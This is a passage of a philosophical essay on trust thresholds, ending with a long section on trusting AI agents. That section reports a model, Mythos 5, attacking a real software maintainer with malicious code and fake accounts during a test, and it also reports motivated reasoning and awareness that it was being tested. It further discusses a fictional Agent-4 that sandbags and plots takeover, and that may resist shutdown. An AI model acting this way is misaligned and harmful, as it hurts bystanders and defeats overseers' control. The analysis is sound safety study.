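The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Setting k to 10 gives a threshold of about 0.91, in line with the American criminal standard mentioned earlier. The civil standard is lower because a mistake in either direction is about equally bad in a dispute over money, so k is 1.

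The shopkeeper faces different costs. She stands to gain £10 if she trusts an honest man with the till and to lose £90 if she trusts a thief, so she should not trust anyone with it whose chance of being a thief is above 0.1. If the chance is 0.3, a court would have to acquit him of planning to rob her, but she should still not give him the keys. Refusing him is not a punishment, and she may be able to offer him work in the stockroom.

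Her figures leave out what an honest man loses when she turns him away. If she counts that loss as £80, she has £90 to gain by trusting an honest man and £90 to lose by trusting a thief, so she can trust him if the chance that he is a thief is below 0.5. If every shop in town turns away people with convictions, his loss is greater still, and a refusal starts to resemble a second punishment. If money goes missing and she dismisses him as a thief, he could lose his good name as well as his job, so she should want much stronger evidence for that than for moving him off the till while she looks into it.

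Giving someone power over other people is even less like convicting him of a crime. Suppose a charity is choosing a treasurer, and the best candidate, if honest, would do £10,000 more good than the runner-up, whom everyone knows to be honest. If he is a crook, he would cost the charity £1 million. The trustees should appoint him only if they are about 99 per cent sure of him. He has no right to the post, and a mistake would hurt the people the charity helps, who have no say in the appointment. The trustees would be reckless to choose him at 95 per cent on the grounds that nobody has proved anything against him.

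### What people owe an organisation

An organisation makes commitments, so it can betray people, as a charity betrays its donors if it spends their donations on cars for the directors. It does not follow that donors can wrong the charity by doubting it. A charity has no feelings to hurt and does not need a friend's encouragement, so the arguments from friendship and from hurtful beliefs apply only to the people in it. A donor may owe the treasurer an apology for deciding that she is a crook because the charity has lost money, but owes nobody an apology for asking to see the accounts.

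An organisation has a better case if it appeals to fairness. A company on trial for a crime is entitled to have its guilt proved, since a wrongful conviction could ruin its owners and put its staff out of work. An official who ignores a complaint from a tenants' association because most of its members are immigrants does those members the same kind of injustice that Greenleaf did Marge. But an airline has to satisfy regulators that it can fly safely before it carries passengers, and it cannot demand a licence on the grounds that nobody has proved it dangerous.

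People's reluctance to insult strangers can make organisations harder to check, because organisations deal with the public through individuals. A safety inspector who has come to like a factory's manager may feel awkward about asking for the maintenance records, as if she were calling him a liar. He may be honest and not know that someone else has falsified them. If the law requires every factory to hand over its records once a year, she can ask for them without accusing him of anything.

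## Whether the needs of the one who trusts can justify trust

People sometimes have their own reasons for wanting to trust someone. A patient may want to stop worrying about her doctor and checking up on him. A woman with nowhere to live may need a flat that only one landlord will let to her. A lonely man may want a friend, and he will not make one while he treats everybody as a possible cheat.

None of these needs makes the doctor, the landlord or the new acquaintance any more honest. The woman can get the flat without trusting the landlord if she is willing to hand over the money, but the patient and the lonely man need to change their own attitudes.

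### Trust that relieves worry

Coping trust is Frost-Arnold's term for trust that someone chooses because it simplifies her planning or relieves her anxiety. For example, a patient faces a minor procedure, barely knows her doctor and has read that oversight of doctors in her area is lax. Investigating him would take a long time and mostly make her more anxious, so she decides to take it as given that he is trustworthy and plans her recovery on that basis.

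She does not have to believe it, since Frost-Arnold counts acceptance as trust. But pretending to trust him would not help her, because she would have no reason to stop thinking about what might go wrong.

Frost-Arnold makes this argument for cases where betrayal would do little harm. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the doctor will cut corners and leave the patient with a scar she would pay £400 to avoid. Even a perfect investigation would save her only £20 on average, which is too little to justify spending a week of evenings reading about him. If the operation were on her heart, and carelessness could do harm she valued at £400,000, the same 5 per cent chance would make a perfect investigation worth up to £20,000, provided she could go to another surgeon.

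The patient's relief also depends on letting her guard down. Frost-Arnold cites Karen Jones's observation that people who are confident in someone stop looking for ways to protect themselves from that person. Before a minor procedure, the patient gives up little by letting her guard down. Before heart surgery, she might give up a second opinion that would save her life. People awaiting heart surgery also have far more anxiety to relieve, so they are more tempted by coping trust even though the argument for it fails in their case.

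Even before a minor procedure, acceptance may relieve less of the patient's anxiety than she hopes. It will save her time, because she can book a week off work without making a second plan. But she still thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the doctor will cut corners, and she may lie awake worrying about it. Frost-Arnold could answer that much of this anxiety comes from dwelling on one's vulnerability, and that a person can dwell on it less without changing her estimate of the risk.

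### Infants and others who cannot refuse

Babies trust people without weighing anything up. Baier thought that infants trust their carers from the start, until something destroys that trust. She wrote in 1986 that a child "cannot trust at will any more than experienced adults can", but Frost-Arnold notes that Baier later said only that people rarely decide to trust. Children learn to tell honest people from liars partly with the help of adults they already trust, so some trust has to come before any weighing of evidence.

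Babies' need for care explains why it is good that they trust, and why it is so bad to betray them. It does not make their parents trustworthy, since a neglected baby needs care as much as a loved baby does. Some adults are nearly as dependent. A man who cannot feed himself after a stroke may trust his carer without ever having decided to, but unlike a baby, he can ask whether the carer deserves his trust.

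An adult with no alternative can also rely on someone while thinking badly of him. Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015) describes a single mother between homes to whom a wealthy landlord has promised the perfect flat at a great price. He has not drawn up the lease yet but asks for a deposit and invites her to move in right away. Suppose the deposit is £1,000, which she will lose if he is a swindler. If he is honest, having the flat is worth £4,000 more to her than having nowhere to live. Her trust threshold is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. If she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he is honest, paying him leaves her £500 better off on average, even though she thinks he is probably a swindler.

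Holton would not call this reliance if she has concluded that the landlord will cheat her, because he holds that you cannot rely on someone to do what you believe he will not do. He might call it gambling. Whatever we call it, she is right to pay, and her low opinion of the landlord is useful because it gives her a reason to ask for a receipt, bring a witness and stay on the waiting list for other flats.

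### Relationships that cannot do without trust

Simpson argues that trust is worth more than the help it brings. He imagines an egoist who cares about other people only so far as their welfare affects her own. She would value trust as an efficient way to get them to cooperate, but she would live among other people without really living with them. Simpson adds that threats and manipulation sometimes work better than trust, but that something is still lost when people use them. If you threaten a friend to make him keep a promise, you treat him as a tool, even if he keeps it.

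The lonely man therefore has a good reason to start trusting people before he is sure of them. But this is a reason to trust someone or other, not any particular person. If two members of his chess club seem equally friendly, and he hears that one of them borrows money and never repays it, his loneliness gives him no reason to choose that one.

Once he has a close friend, his need attaches to that person and becomes more dangerous. Simpson observes that abusive relationships can last a long time, because people can endure a great deal of domination and come to accept what others tell them about themselves. A woman who cannot imagine life without her violent husband needs the relationship badly, but her need is not evidence that he will keep his latest promise to change.

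### How need can distort judgment

The woman's need may also make her husband's promise sound more convincing than it is. If so, people who trust out of need will often misjudge the risk they are taking. In *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) model how this happens. Following the sociologist Richard Emerson, they say that one person depends on another to the extent that she wants what he can provide and cannot get it elsewhere. Dependence makes people anxious. Emerson thought they could respond by leaving the relationship, finding alternatives, joining forces with others or giving the stronger party more status. Weber and colleagues add that a dependent person can feel better without changing her situation, by concluding that the other person is trustworthy.

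They predict that dependent people will look for less information about the other person, read ambiguous signs in his favour, overestimate the chance that he will honour their trust, and trust him too soon. For example, an entrepreneur who cannot afford to launch a product may take money from the first investor who offers it and hardly look into the investor's reputation. Their most extreme example is the hostage crisis that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. By their account, many captives helped the hostage-takers instead of the people trying to free them.

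Dependence may give the other person more opportunity to behave badly. A landlord with dozens of would-be tenants loses little by cheating one. *General Exploitation Theory* points out that dependence can make people easier to exploit by making it harder for them to leave, although it does not always lead to exploitation. Weber and colleagues add that someone who looks desperate may get less in return for her trust, because the other person can attribute that trust to desperation. A truster's estimate of the other person's trustworthiness should therefore often fall as her need grows, but on this model it tends to rise.

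Rash trust sometimes benefits the person who trusts. Weber and colleagues cite an experiment with an investment game in which people who sent their partner all their money did best on average. Those who sent a small or moderate amount did worse than those who sent nothing, because partners took a partial investment as a sign of distrust. A desperate investor might do well by sending everything, but a calm investor who knew how partners react would also do well, without having to misjudge anyone.

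### Experiments on dependence

The main experimental support for the model comes from Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2015), in *Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*. *Who you gonna trust?* (2015), by two of the same researchers, describes the four experiments. In the first, people negotiated over a consignment of mobile phones, and those with a good alternative buyer trusted their partner less than those without one. In the second, an investment game, those who could switch partners sent less money. In the last two, participants imagined being a typist deciding whether to give a new client a free sample, and those in a more powerful position were less willing to give one.

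The free sample is ambiguous evidence. A typist who badly needs work gains more if the client comes back, so she could sensibly offer a sample without thinking any better of him. The fourth experiment is more informative because the researchers also asked participants what they thought of the client. People with less power hoped more strongly that he was benevolent and were more inclined to believe it. According to Eller College of Management, their lack of power did not significantly affect their view of his ability or integrity.

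Later results mostly point the other way. *Relative Power and Interpersonal Trust* (du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 24 studies with 10,531 participants and concludes that both people in an unequal pair trust each other less than equals do, because each sees more of a conflict of interest. Its supplement describes 16 of these studies, and in 13 of them the less powerful people trusted significantly less than equals on at least one measure. Two studies measured trust based on the other person's perceived benevolence, the kind of trust in which Schilke and colleagues found their effect. In one, the less powerful people had less of this trust than the more powerful, and in the other there was no significant difference.

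One of the 16 studies closely repeated the investment game in which some people could switch partners, with about 50 people in each condition. It found no significant difference between those with more power and those with less (p = 0.27), and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the original. Groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation, so the original effect may be real but smaller. The supplement also mentions Wu and Wilkes's objection that people with attractive alternatives do not need to trust their partner. If they are right, the game may measure how much people need to trust rather than how trustworthy they think their partner is.

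Many of the 24 studies compared people of different rank at work, but Weber and colleagues' model concerns people who want something they cannot get elsewhere. An employee can have less power than his manager without wanting favours from her. The newer studies therefore do not refute the model, though they leave it with fairly weak support. People may think wishfully about those they depend on, but the experiments do not show that everyone in need is prone to this.

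A more favourable opinion can also be more accurate. The participants in the experiment with 56 videos were too suspicious of strangers, so a need that made them more optimistic would have made their opinions more accurate, though only by luck. Such a need would be less helpful to someone dealing with a landlord who seeks out desperate tenants.

### Counting a need only once

A need can still justify relying on someone if the truster keeps her estimate of his intentions separate from it. Suppose one landlord in 20 is a swindler. Swindlers always ask for a deposit before there is a lease, and honest landlords do so 10 per cent of the time. When the landlord asks the single mother for a deposit, her credence that he is honest should fall from 0.95 to

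(0.95 × 0.1)/(0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.66.

But she badly wants the flat, so she may tell herself that many honest landlords are disorganised. If she decides that half of honest landlords would ask for a deposit this early, her credence that this one is honest falls only to about 0.90.

She should be willing to pay at either credence, because both are above her threshold of 0.2, but the mistake still matters. Suppose she could find out for certain whether he is honest by taking a day off work, which would cost her £150. At a credence of 0.66, the check would save her about £340 on average, so she should make it. At 0.90, it would seem to save her only about £100, so she would skip it.

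Her mistake could also mislead other people. Suppose a neighbour who already has a decent home would gain only £250 by taking a flat from the same landlord. The neighbour's threshold is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8, so she should pay him if the probability that he is honest is 0.90, but not if it is 0.66. If the single mother tells her that he is almost certainly honest, the neighbour may hand over a deposit that she should have kept.

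The single mother's need already makes her threshold 0.2, lower than the neighbour's 0.8. If it also raises her estimate, she counts the need twice.

Keeping the two apart is harder for the patient, whose relief depends on not thinking about the risk. She might estimate the risk once, decide to go ahead, and return to the question only if she learns something new. The lonely man has a similar difficulty, because a friend would not like being constantly reassessed. But he only has to be willing to listen if someone brings him evidence that his friend has cheated people.

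### Judging for someone who does not need the help

People who deceive themselves in this way usually do not know it. One test is to ask whether you would judge the same evidence the same way for someone who did not need the help. The single mother could imagine that her neighbour had described the landlord and asked whether he sounded honest. Her answer should match her own opinion of him, but the neighbour could still be right to refuse to pay the deposit, having less to gain.

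Asking a real outsider is better than imagining one, because it is easy to imagine the neighbour agreeing. Weber and colleagues expect observers with nothing at stake to take a less favourable view than the dependent person does. The single mother should therefore tell someone else what the landlord said and did, without revealing which answer she hopes for.

If the single mother and the outsider disagree, the outsider may be wrong. She may have noticed something she forgot to mention, such as how warmly the other tenants greeted the landlord. But she should be able to say what it was. If she can only say how much she needs the flat, she should lower her estimate.

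The test compares two judgments of the same evidence, so it will not reveal evidence that she avoided collecting. This is a serious gap if dependent people look for less information. She should also ask what she would tell the neighbour to find out before paying. If the answer is who owns the building, she should check that herself.

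## Whether to credit an AI system with good intentions

Many companies now give AI systems tasks that take hours, along with passwords, internet access and some discretion about how to do the work. Often nobody checks each step. A manager who delegates work this way is in much the same position as the shopkeeper. She has limited evidence about what the system would do if it had the chance to cause harm, but good practical reasons to let it do the job.

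### Trusting an AI system or only relying on it

If trust leaves a person open to betrayal, she can trust an AI system only if it is the kind of thing that can betray her. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that trusting or distrusting something is one way of treating it as a person.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but they want developers to be consistent. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic discusses Claude much as if it were a person and asks it to be honest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has instead proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without being an agent, yet he also counts on its honesty to keep it safe. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that something without agency can be neither honest nor dishonest. Bengio's system could be reliable, as a calculator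 is, and they think his safety argument should rest on that reliability.

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a less demanding definition of trustworthiness, as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that an artefact's functions give it obligations of a kind, so a program for reading X-rays could be trustworthy without being a person. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments in the required sense.

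*Intentional machines* (2022) defends trust in medical AI against charges that such trust is confused or dangerous. It separates a system's reliability and competence from its intentions, which it calls "technically mediated". On a natural reading, these are the intentions of the people who design and use the system, so a patient who trusts an X-ray program is trusting its makers. This makes sense if the program does what they intended. But an AI agent may do something neither its makers nor its users wanted, and their good intentions then do little to help predict its behavior.

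The manager can rely on the system no matter who is right about the word "trust". Like the shopkeeper, she still has reason to care about the system's motives.

### What an AI system could intend

Someone can ask about an AI system's motives without deciding whether it is conscious. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that if its opponent blocks one route, it looks for another. An AI system has an intention in this minimal sense if something in it steers its actions towards a result in many circumstances and finds new means when the old ones fail. It has good intentions if it also avoids harming people and respects the limits of its task, even when breaking them would help it finish and nobody would notice.

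In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the development of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) similarly tell readers who doubt that an AI system understands anything to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". They also explain how a system could acquire bad intentions that nobody gave it. Developers reward it mainly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range they cannot tell honest claims from claims that only look honest. The system may therefore come to pursue success and treat the rules as a nuisance, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only when he has to.

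Such a system can be dangerous without wishing anyone ill, because it may give too little weight to harming other people when avoiding that harm would interfere with its task.

### Why the evidence is inconclusive

A manager can find out whether a model can write a program by asking it to write one. It is harder to find out whether the model would misbehave if it had the chance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem".

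One difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's published figures for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43 per cent of the test transcripts, reviewers with tools for examining the model's internal states judged that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes what the model does, or in which direction. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks its developers are testing its conduct, or worse than usual if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and so nobody would get hurt.

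Most advanced models write out a chain of thought before they act, but this is inconclusive evidence of their intentions. It may omit what led to the action or include a reason that played no part in it. Kant doubted people's accounts of their own motives, and a model's account of itself deserves no more confidence than theirs.

Good behaviour during training is also ambiguous evidence of an AI system's intentions. OpenAI warns that future models with more awareness of their situation could fake good behaviour during training. A model that behaves well in training to keep its present goals would do so whether those goals were good or bad, so its behaviour is weak evidence of which they are.

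Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a human case in which Melanie plans to steal all of her victim's money and prepares by being helpful and cooperative. Each kind act, taken alone, gives the victim a reason to trust her. The same act is a reason for distrust when considered as part of the plan, but the victim doesn't know about the plan.

### What Mythos 5 did and what it said

In July 2026 a model's misbehavior gave researchers unusually good evidence. UK AISI had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulated network, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI's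 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

In 122 runs of the exercise, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the model's share at 9 runs out of 43.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, the researchers were still unsure when the model had understood it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it had reasonably believed the maintainer was fictional, the attack would be evidence of a mistake rather than bad intentions.

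Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access or asked it about the situation.

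After about four additions, Mythos 5 said in most samples that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But in every sample where it continued the task, it attacked, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

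Mythos 5 also argued badly for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported that conclusion. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

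The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Clifford's shipowner likewise talked himself into believing that his ship was safe. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an earlier warning from Owain Evans and co-authors that requiring an AI system only to say what it believes may give it an incentive to believe whatever is convenient. If a manager had asked Mythos 5 whether its target was real, its answer might therefore have been sincere, in whatever sense a model can be sincere, but useless for judging the danger.

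Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Nothing in the investigation suggests that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer. But a model that attacks strangers to finish an exercise is untrustworthy even if it doesn't want to hurt them, much like a babysitter who leaves a child alone to finish an errand.

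Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they could not verify independently. Their evidence that training favoured finishing tasks is indirect. Their evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions is stronger, because it comes from comparing what the model said with what it did.

### Holding back for different reasons

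To see how common such attacks are, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. When a model did not complete an attack, they also examined why it had stopped.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver an attack | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
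| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult, so its restraint may not reflect good intentions. A more capable model with the same priorities might succeed, and OpenAI's two later models attacked more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same trend.

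The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks went beyond its instructions even in a simulation.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the drop in attacks. The AISI researchers say they cannot be confident that better training is the cause.

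A model's good behavior should count as evidence of good intentions only when it had some temptation to behave badly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found four, all in exercises where someone had told Claude it had no internet access when in fact it did. That is a tiny proportion, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no opportunity or reason to break in anywhere. In AISI's exercise, where Mythos 5 had both, it overstepped in about one run in five.

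### The decision about Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, people must make a very high-stakes decision on inconclusive evidence. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, an AI system better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety research, as though it had been holding back. Measurements of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking control from humans, even when its work involves neither. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that each anomaly could be an ordinary quirk, but that together they suggest Agent-4 is working against the company.

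A committee of company leaders and government officials hears both sides. The worried researchers want to stop using Agent-4. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, with goals other than those its developers intended. They also say that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty, both of which seem extreme and unlikely.

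The trust threshold shows how much the second argument has to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control to a misaligned AI would be a loss of 100, and that a well-intentioned Agent-4 would preserve America's lead at no loss. If slowing down gives China a 40 per cent chance of taking the lead, and the committee counts a Chinese lead as a loss of 50, slowing down costs 20 on average. Continuing is better only if the probability that Agent-4 is well intentioned is above

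(100 − 20)/100 = 0.8.

The threshold is 0.96 if a Chinese lead would be a loss of only 10, and 0.6 if it would be as bad as losing control to an AI.

Suppose the committee began with a credence of 0.9 that Agent-4 was well intentioned, and that each of the two warning signs is three times as likely if it was not. If the signs are independent, the credence should fall to 0.5. The evidence is then as inconclusive as it could be, yet 0.5 is below all three thresholds. The executives treat inconclusive evidence as a reason to continue, as if Agent-4 were a defendant whom the committee must acquit unless the researchers prove their case. But the committee is deciding whether to leave Agent-4 in a position of great power, which is more like choosing a charity's treasurer.

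### When a rival is catching up

The executives could make a better argument from the race. If DeepCent wins, it too may do so with a system that nobody can trust. Suppose its AI also has an even chance of being misaligned. A Chinese lead would then mean an average loss of 75 instead of 50, the loss from slowing down would be 30, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. A committee with a credence of 0.75 should then continue, although without the race it should stop.

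This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that continuing would prevent the rival from building a dangerous system. In the ending where the committee votes 6–4 to continue, China builds its own misaligned AI anyway, and the two countries' systems make a deal that leaves both populations at their mercy.

Both sides can also use the argument. If each country goes ahead with a system that it is 80 per cent sure is well intentioned, and the two risks are independent, there is only a 64 per cent chance that both systems are. As in an arms race, each side puts the other in more danger by guarding against losing.

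The committee could also pause to investigate before deciding whether to continue or give up the lead. Suppose a month's investigation would settle the question and the delay itself adds a loss of 5. At a credence of 0.5, investigating first then has an expected loss of 15, compared with 50 for continuing and 20 for slowing down for good.

The chief executive offers a different compromise, in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. In the ending where the company continues, quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. If the extra training would have removed the signs whether or not it changed Agent-4's goals, their disappearance should not have reassured anyone.

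In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Investigators catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shut it down. OpenBrain loses its lead and ends up level with DeepCent, but it has five times as much computing power because the government has had OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of theirs. Neither ending is evidence about what would happen in reality, since *AI 2027* makes Agent-4 misaligned before the committee meets. *AI 2027* also says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

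AI Futures Project has since revisited the case in a new scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It explains that 2027 was the team's most likely single year for superhuman AI when it published *AI 2027*, and is not its median forecast. The new scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, instead of a clear domestic lead. It also assumes that making AI safe is slightly easier, and drops the assumption that Agent-4 would accept being shut down.

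That last change makes refusing to trust Agent-4 riskier, since it may resist. But the risk exists largely because OpenBrain has already let Agent-4 run much of its daily work. If the company had asked the same question before giving the system so much power, it could have refused with less risk.

In the new scenario, the human experts again find the test results ambiguous. The White House orders a shutdown because it will not run an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned". This standard gives the right answer here, but would let the government keep running a system with a 45 per cent chance of being misaligned. A 20 per cent chance would be too high on the figures above, or 30 per cent if the Chinese system were equally doubtful.

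### Many copies of one agent

The stakes also depend on how widely people use a system. A firm with 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a thief, should expect about ten thieves and can budget for them. If the firm runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of bad intentions, most likely none of the copies will be bad, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will be. The expected number of bad actors is ten in both cases, but only the firm with the model has a real chance of losing everything at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat all the copies of Agent-4 as a single agent for much the same reason, since the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation.

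A manager might therefore be right to let a model draft one department's newsletters but wrong to let it run every department's payments, even though her estimate of its intentions should be the same in both cases.

### Learning about a model by trusting it

Gambetta's argument about distrust applies to AI systems too. If nobody gave a model real freedom, nobody would know how it would use that freedom. AISI learned a great deal about Mythos 5 by leaving it connected to the internet.

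But the maintainer of the software project bore part of the risk without having agreed to it, whereas the shopkeeper who tries out an employee mainly risks her own money. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests, according to Anthropic, and the follow-up experiments used simulations.

Testing a model in simulations protects bystanders but gives weaker evidence, since models often recognize simulations. A model that can tell which opportunities are real could behave well in simulations and misbehave only when the opportunity is real, so even many good results in simulations would not prove much. Small real tasks are more informative if they include some temptation to misbehave, but they are a reasonable test only if the person who sets them can bear the loss.

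### Whether trust improves an AI system

A model might behave as if it wanted to live up to people's trust, because its training data contains many examples of people doing so. Showing confidence in it could then improve its behavior, whether or not it feels anything.

The 2026 experiments don't test this directly, because Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the models knew about their target, not how much confidence anyone showed in them. Still, the results are not encouraging. When Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that attacking would hurt a real person, but had to draw that conclusion itself, it attacked every time. When it was also explicitly told not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 samples. A manager who left such a model to use its own judgement, as a way of showing trust in it, would have done worse than one who gave it a rule.

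Suspecting a test also seems to make models behave better. Opus 5.5 was more inclined than earlier Anthropic models to think it might be being tested, and this generally led it not to attack. Most people in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, by contrast, responded badly to control. The comparison is loose, though, because a model that suspects a test may be working out what its testers want rather than responding to distrust.

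Developers need therapeutic trust less than the shopkeeper does, because they can retrain a model. But retraining may only teach the model to look trustworthy, and developers would still have difficulty telling whether its intentions have changed or only its behavior.

### What people might owe an AI system

If suspecting an AI system could wrong it, people might owe it the benefit of the doubt. The argument from friendship is weak here, because most users have no history with the system, and user and system have not chosen each other as friends do. The argument from hurtful beliefs works only if the system can be hurt, which nobody has established.

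Fairness is a somewhat better reason to credit an AI system with good intentions. If some AI systems have interests of their own, it would be unfair to assume that Opus 5.5 would attack people just because Mythos 5 did. But accuracy already requires people to judge each model on the evidence about that model. Fairness would not require them to be more confident in Opus 5.5's intentions than that evidence supports, or to give it their passwords.

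An AI system may also lose less than a person when someone wrongly refuses to trust it. An employee who loses his job still has to pay the rent. The safety researchers in *AI 2027* want to put Agent-4 "on ice", but if they were wrong, the company could restart it exactly as it was. Anyone who thinks a system might have interests therefore has a reason to suspend it rather than delete it. Suspension would protect a well-intentioned system without requiring anyone to rely on a dangerous one.

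### Users and developers who need a trustworthy system

A patient who can't get a doctor's appointment may need good advice from an AI system. That need gives her a reason to consult it, since poor advice may be better than none, but it doesn't improve the advice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out when a person should believe what an AI system tells her. Some philosophers hold that a layperson should replace her own reasons with an expert's judgement. Lange thinks deferring to AI in this way is riskier, because a system that is usually right can seem infallible and may give no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong.

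On this account, she should add the system's output to her other evidence. By default, she should defer to a system with a well-established advantage. She should hold back if the question is outside the field in which the system has been validated, if the system makes recurring errors, if a comparably reliable expert disagrees, or if she knows something relevant that the output probably does not reflect. The account does not include how badly she needs an answer among these considerations.

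These conditions concern whether the system is right about the world, which may be nearly all a patient reading a diagnosis needs to know. A company that lets a system act for it also needs to know what the system will do with its access, and a record of accurate answers does not settle that. For example, Mythos 5 often answered correctly that an attack would hurt someone but still attacked.

Developers can need a system to be trustworthy even more than users do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research and computer security, and its leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the risks. This fits Weber and colleagues' prediction that people who depend on another party interpret ambiguous signs in that party's favour. The company could check its judgement by asking what it would conclude if DeepCent's system, which it has no wish to use, showed the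 same warning signs.

### Extending a system's freedom

There is still a good case for giving AI systems more freedom as evidence about them accumulates, because refusing forever would lose the good that trustworthy systems could do. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an everyday case in which people at first approve every purchase an AI assistant makes and later let it make small ones alone.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the possible loss. As a rough statistical rule, if a system has behaved well on all n independent occasions, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below 3/n. Suppose a single lapse would do 1,000 times as much damage as a good run does good. Using the system is then worthwhile only if the probability that it will behave well is above about 0.999, so a manager would want around 3,000 clean occasions. These would have to resemble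 the work she has in mind, and the system must not have been able to tell that they were tests.

A busy model could pass that number in a day, which no human employee could. But its successor may have different intentions. Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of the simulated scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, while OpenAI's models went from 0 to 32 per cent over three versions. A manager who installs an update should therefore treat the old model's record as only indirect evidence about the new one.

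A company could instead treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. It would make sure that an authorised person could always stop the model mid-task. Companies are already this cautious with senior staff they believe to be honest, so the caution need not imply a low opinion of the model.

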